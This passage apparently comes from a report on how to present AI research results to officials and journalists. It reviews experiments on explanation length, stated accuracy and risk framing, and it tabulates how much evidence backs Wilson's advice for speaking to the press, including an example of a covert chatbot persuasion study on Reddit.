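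In a further experiment in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the answer was no more accurate. This suggests that a ten-page description of a test result may seem better supported than a one-page description of it. When the researchers changed the explanations so that their wording matched the model's confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Similarly, in the research on official statistics, people noticed uncertainty when writers stated it.

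Stated accuracy figures also affect how much people trust a system. In 2019, Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach told participants how accurate a prediction model was, then let them watch it make predictions. Participants' trust depended on both the stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed. What they observed could also change the effect of the stated figure, a correction that officials don't get if they only read about a system.

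The best evidence on whether to use a ratio or two percentages comes from medicine. In 2011 Elie Akl and colleagues reviewed 35 studies of how people respond to different ways of presenting health risks. People found a treatment more effective and more persuasive when they read the proportional reduction in risk than when they read the reduction in percentage points, although they understood the two about equally well. If the same is true of AI, "up to four times more accurate" will impress readers of the Microsoft diagnosis study more than "83% against 22%", but they won't understand the result any better.

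Describing a result as a success or a failure can also change how people judge it. In 1988 Irwin Levin and Gary Gaeth found that people rated minced beef more highly when it was described as "75% lean" than as "25% fat". The difference was smaller among people who had tasted the beef. A writer reporting that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of certain research tasks without help can add, in a few words, that they did not complete the other 54% without help. Giving both numbers is fairer to readers who will never use the agents.

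### Advice for talking to the press

Wilson gives researchers who speak to journalists advice on human-like words, unrealistic expectations and ethical failures. The paper draws on general guides to science communication and reports no experiments, so any evidence for its advice comes from other people's research.

| Advice | Evidence from the experiments above |
|---|---|
| Replace a human-like word if another word will do | Tested, with little or no immediate effect on readers' views |
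| Say what a word such as "reason" means, and describe the test behind it | None |
| Accept the audience's metaphors, then explain the technology's actual limits | Indirect: after a video about how language models work, people relied less on inconsistent answers |
| Mention older successes to show that research takes time | None |
| After an ethical failure, say what the researchers should have done instead | None |

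The first piece of advice is still worth following when the new word is more accurate. "The chatbot invented a court case" is better than "the chatbot hallucinated" because more readers will know what happened, even if their opinions of AI don't change.

The advice to accept metaphors seems sensible, though nobody has tested it directly. Wilson notes that people attribute thoughts even to lamps and umbrellas, so correcting a journalist for saying that a chatbot "understands" the law is likely to waste the interview. A researcher could agree that the word is a natural one to use, then explain that the chatbot answers most exam questions correctly but sometimes cites cases that don't exist.

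Wilson suggests talking about older successes such as search engines and spam filters, and about the decades between Eliza, a simple chatbot from 1966, and modern assistants such as Siri. These examples show that language technology can be useful without being spectacular. They need more care in 2026, because an official could conclude from them that AI always takes decades to mature, and so dismiss it. AI saturated the FrontierMath Tier 4 benchmark in 14 months.

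Wilson gives an example of an ethical failure in which researchers secretly ran a chatbot on a Reddit forum to study how persuasive it was. The forum's moderators were shocked, and asked for an apology and for the results to remain unpublished. Wilson recommends explaining how the researchers could have reached the same goal properly, or why they should never have pursued it. A journalist will probably also ask whether the chatbot changed anyone's mind. The answer is a claim about what the chatbot can do, and it needs its own evidence, however badly the researchers behaved.
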